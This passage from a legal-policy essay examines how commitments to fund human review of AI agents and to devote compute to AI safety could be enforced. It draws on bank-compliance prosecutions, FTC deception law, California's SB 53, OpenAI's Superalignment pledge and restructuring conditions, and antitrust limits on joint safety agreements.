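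A flat budget does more damage the faster the work grows. If a bank's transactions grow by 10 percent a year for nine years, a flat budget provides about 58 percent less money per transaction at the end. An AI developer whose agents take twice as many actions as six months earlier has halved its review budget per action if it hasn't increased the total. The prosecutors' approach could therefore work under a duty of adequacy without anyone naming the right number. Prosecutors would need evidence of internal warnings, growing workloads and a decision not to pay for more oversight.

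The penalty was severe because the law allows a fine of up to $500,000 for every day a bank lacks a functioning program. In her remarks on the case, Monaco, then the deputy attorney general, said the failure lasted from the start of 2014 to the end of October 2023. That is 3,591 days, or about $1.8 billion at the maximum rate. The actual criminal penalty was also about $1.8 billion, but it included forfeited money, so the match is partly a coincidence. A daily fine suits understaffing well because a company that puts off hiring is fined for every day of the delay.

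Legal Newsline reports that the plea came with three years under a monitor and five years of probation. The monitor oversees the program as a whole, so the test is whether the program is adequate, not whether TD spends a stated sum. The national bank regulator separately capped the assets of TD's US retail banks. Like a cap on a developer's agents, this keeps a company from growing further beyond its ability to oversee its own activities.

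Prosecutors couldn't easily bring the same case against an AI developer, because the American frontier AI laws adopted so far don't make inadequate oversight a crime. A case like Boeing's is more plausible, since deceiving a federal agency is already a crime. If a developer hid a dangerous test result from CAISI, it could end up negotiating with the Justice Department over how many reviewers it must have. But they would agree on the number only after the damage was done, and neither side would have to show that it was enough.

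### When a false number breaks the law

A company's own statements can also create legal risk before any accident. The FTC Act bans deceptive business practices as well as the unfair ones at issue in the Wyndham case. Under the FTC's 1983 policy statement, a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something material, meaning something likely to affect their choices. The agency presumes that express claims are material. It doesn't have to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone or that a particular customer relied on the claim.

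The FTC has long used the FTC Act against companies that broke their own privacy promises. It usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive statement, so it obtains an order and seeks fines if the company violates it. Facebook's $5 billion penalty in 2019 came after the FTC accused it of violating a 2012 order over misleading privacy claims. If an AI developer made false claims about how many human reviewers it had, a settlement could likewise set a minimum number, which the FTC could then enforce. Private citizens can't sue under the FTC Act, although state consumer laws sometimes let them bring similar claims.

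Promises about the future are harder to enforce than statements of fact. The claim "We employ 40 reviewers" is false if the company employs 25, but "We will employ 40 reviewers next year" isn't necessarily deceptive if the company sincerely planned to hire them and then changed its mind. The FTC would have a much better case if the company never had a realistic plan to hire them, or kept advertising the promise after abandoning it.

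California's SB 53 covers safety claims more directly. It bars frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. Large developers also may not mislead the public about whether they follow their published safety frameworks. The ban doesn't cover statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances.

A separate provision penalizes a large developer for failing to comply with its own framework, and it is probably the more useful of the two for staffing. If the framework promises 40 reviewers and the company has 25, the attorney general doesn't have to show that anyone was misled. But the company could lower the number in its framework to 25 and publish its reasons. Mondaq explains that large developers must report major changes to their frameworks within 30 days. Requiring notice before the change would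 have been better, because the attorney general would have time to object while the 40 reviewers were still there.

### Could anyone enforce OpenAI's pledge?

OpenAI's 20 percent pledge predates SB 53, so any claim has to rest on older law.

OpenAI promised 20 percent of the compute it had secured by July 2023. Someone could calculate that amount from its records once the parties settled what "secured" meant. The schedule is a larger problem than the amount. The pledge covered four years, ending in July 2027, so OpenAI could argue that it still has time. It could also argue that it pledged the compute to the effort of controlling superintelligent AI, as Kahn quotes it, and not to one team, so work elsewhere in the company might count.

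Whether the pledge was material depends on who heard it. It probably mattered a great deal to a researcher deciding whether to join the Superalignment team, and much less to someone choosing a chatbot. The FTC could rely on its presumption that express claims are material, but OpenAI would answer that it didn't make the pledge to sell anything.

Reliance matters mostly in private suits. An ordinary contract needs a bargain, and a public blog post usually isn't one. American courts sometimes enforce a promise without a bargain if the speaker should have expected someone to rely on it, someone did, and it would be unjust to leave that person with the loss. If a researcher gave up a job paying $200,000 more a year because OpenAI had promised her team the chips it needed, she might recover some of the lost pay, but a court would be very unlikely to order OpenAI to provide the chips.

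It is also unclear who would bring the case. A member of the public has no contract with the company and no injury distinct from anyone else's. Investors could allege that the pledge misled them, but to show securities fraud they would generally have to prove that the company knew the pledge was misleading or was reckless about it. Former employees are the best candidates, but they also had the most to lose by suing. Kahn reports that OpenAI had made departing staff sign agreements under which they could lose their vested shares for criticizing the company. Altman said that OpenAI had never enforced the clause and was changing the paperwork.

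The FTC faces fewer of these obstacles, but it would need evidence about what OpenAI intended in July 2023. Managers' later refusals to provide chips are weak evidence of that, since OpenAI could have made the promise sincerely and later found it inconvenient. Based on the public facts, the pledge was probably not enforceable as a minimum share of compute. But if the same words appeared in a safety framework today, California's attorney general could act on a failure to follow them.

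### What two attorneys general obtained from OpenAI

It is clearer who could enforce the commitments OpenAI made in October 2025, when it reorganized its business as a public benefit corporation controlled by a nonprofit foundation. The attorneys general of California and Delaware supervise charities, and OpenAI had begun as one, so they could have challenged the plan, but they agreed not to if OpenAI met certain conditions.

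The conditions they announced give the nonprofit's safety committee the power to require safeguards, including halting a model's release. On safety and security questions, the corporation's directors must consider only its mission and not shareholders' financial interests. These terms establish who decides but don't set a number of reviewers or a share of compute.

The committee could still set a number by refusing to allow a release until, for example, 40 reviewers were on staff. Management would then have to hire them or hold the model back. That is more authority than the Superalignment team had, because that team could only ask for resources. But if the committee accepted an understaffed review team, the attorneys general would have to argue that it had neglected the mission, which is far harder than showing that the company missed a stated minimum.

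### Why companies might stop giving numbers

If developers can be penalized for missing the numbers they publish, cautious lawyers will advise them not to publish any. A developer that promises "40 reviewers" in its framework risks a penalty of up to $1 million if it employs 35, while one that promises "appropriate staff" can employ five and argue that five is appropriate. The Supreme Court had the same concern about government agencies when it declined to enforce the Utah land plan. Enforcing voluntary promises could therefore leave the public with less information than it has now, and the companies that had been most open would bear most of the penalties.

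A mandatory disclosure rule would require every large developer to report, using the same definitions, how many hours its reviewers worked last quarter and how much compute went to monitoring. A false report would be a misstatement of fact, which is easier to prove than a broken promise. These reports wouldn't by themselves set a minimum, but they would let a regulator see if one company employs a tenth as many reviewers as another with a similar workload.

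Forecasts need more lenient treatment than statements of fact, or companies will publish very low forecasts. A law could require each developer to state a planned number for the coming year and let it change the plan with 90 days' notice and an explanation. This would penalize a company that cut its team without warning, but not one that misjudged how much work there would be. A developer could still choose a low number to be safe, so this rule can't replace a legal minimum.

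### Why developers can't just agree on a share

Developers might prefer to promise one another that each will devote, say, 25 percent of its compute to safety. This would address the fear of falling behind that makes a company reluctant to act alone, but it could also be illegal.

The Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. The law firm Holland & Knight explains that courts treat agreements between competitors that only limit output as illegal, whatever the reason. If a restriction is part of a legitimate collaboration, courts weigh its benefits against its harms. An agreement to spend 25 percent of compute on safety is also an agreement to spend no more than 75 percent on everything else, so a customer could challenge it in court as a limit on output. People who prove that an antitrust violation cost them money can recover three times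 their loss.

Good intentions are a weak defense in antitrust cases. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended their ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument that competition itself was dangerous. In 1990 it ruled against lawyers for poor defendants in Washington, D.C., who had jointly stopped taking cases until the city raised their pay, even though many people thought it was far too low.

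The form of an agreement therefore matters. Holland & Knight contrasts a promise to slow development together with a much safer one to invest jointly in safety research while each company sets its own timetable. A common ratio of reviewers to agents probably falls between the two, because it resembles an ordinary safety standard but raises every competitor's costs. A company can also act alone and hope that others follow, as Anthropic did when it committed to embedded evaluators, a commitment OpenAI matched.

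The National Cooperative Research and Production Act offers some protection from antitrust liability. It makes courts weigh the benefits of qualifying joint research, and companies that notify the government within 90 days of signing their agreement are liable only for actual damages rather than triple. For technical standards, it protects the organization that writes the standard but not the companies that take part. Holland & Knight considers this kind of protection only partial. The Act also suits a shared laboratory better than an agreement to limit how companies use their chips.

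Amodei has acknowledged the problem, writing that some forms of coordination would need government mediation or antitrust waivers. Informal encouragement from officials would not be enough. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil Co.* (1940), the Supreme Court held that oil companies had no immunity for a scheme to raise gasoline prices, despite their argument that federal officials had known about and encouraged it. By the same reasoning, the White House accord wouldn't protect its signatories if they added a common safety share to it. The Justice Department can tell companies in a letter that it doesn't plan to sue, but customers and state attorneys general still could.

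The simplest solution is for the government to impose the share itself. Developers that obey a statute or a valid regulation aren't conspiring, and they can lawfully lobby for it together. Congress could also exempt an agreement from antitrust law. The Defense Production Act provides an antitrust defense for certain voluntary agreements that companies make under government supervision for national defense, a term the act defines broadly. An exemption for AI should cover only the agreed safety measures, bar discussion of prices and customers, and expire unless Congress renews it.

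An exemption would also give someone the right to enforce the agreement, which no one had with OpenAI's pledge. Courts generally won't enforce an illegal contract, but if the agreement were lawful, a developer that had given up a quarter of its compute could sue a rival that hadn't, and would have a strong reason to. The government should have the same right, in case the developers all find it easier not to sue each other.
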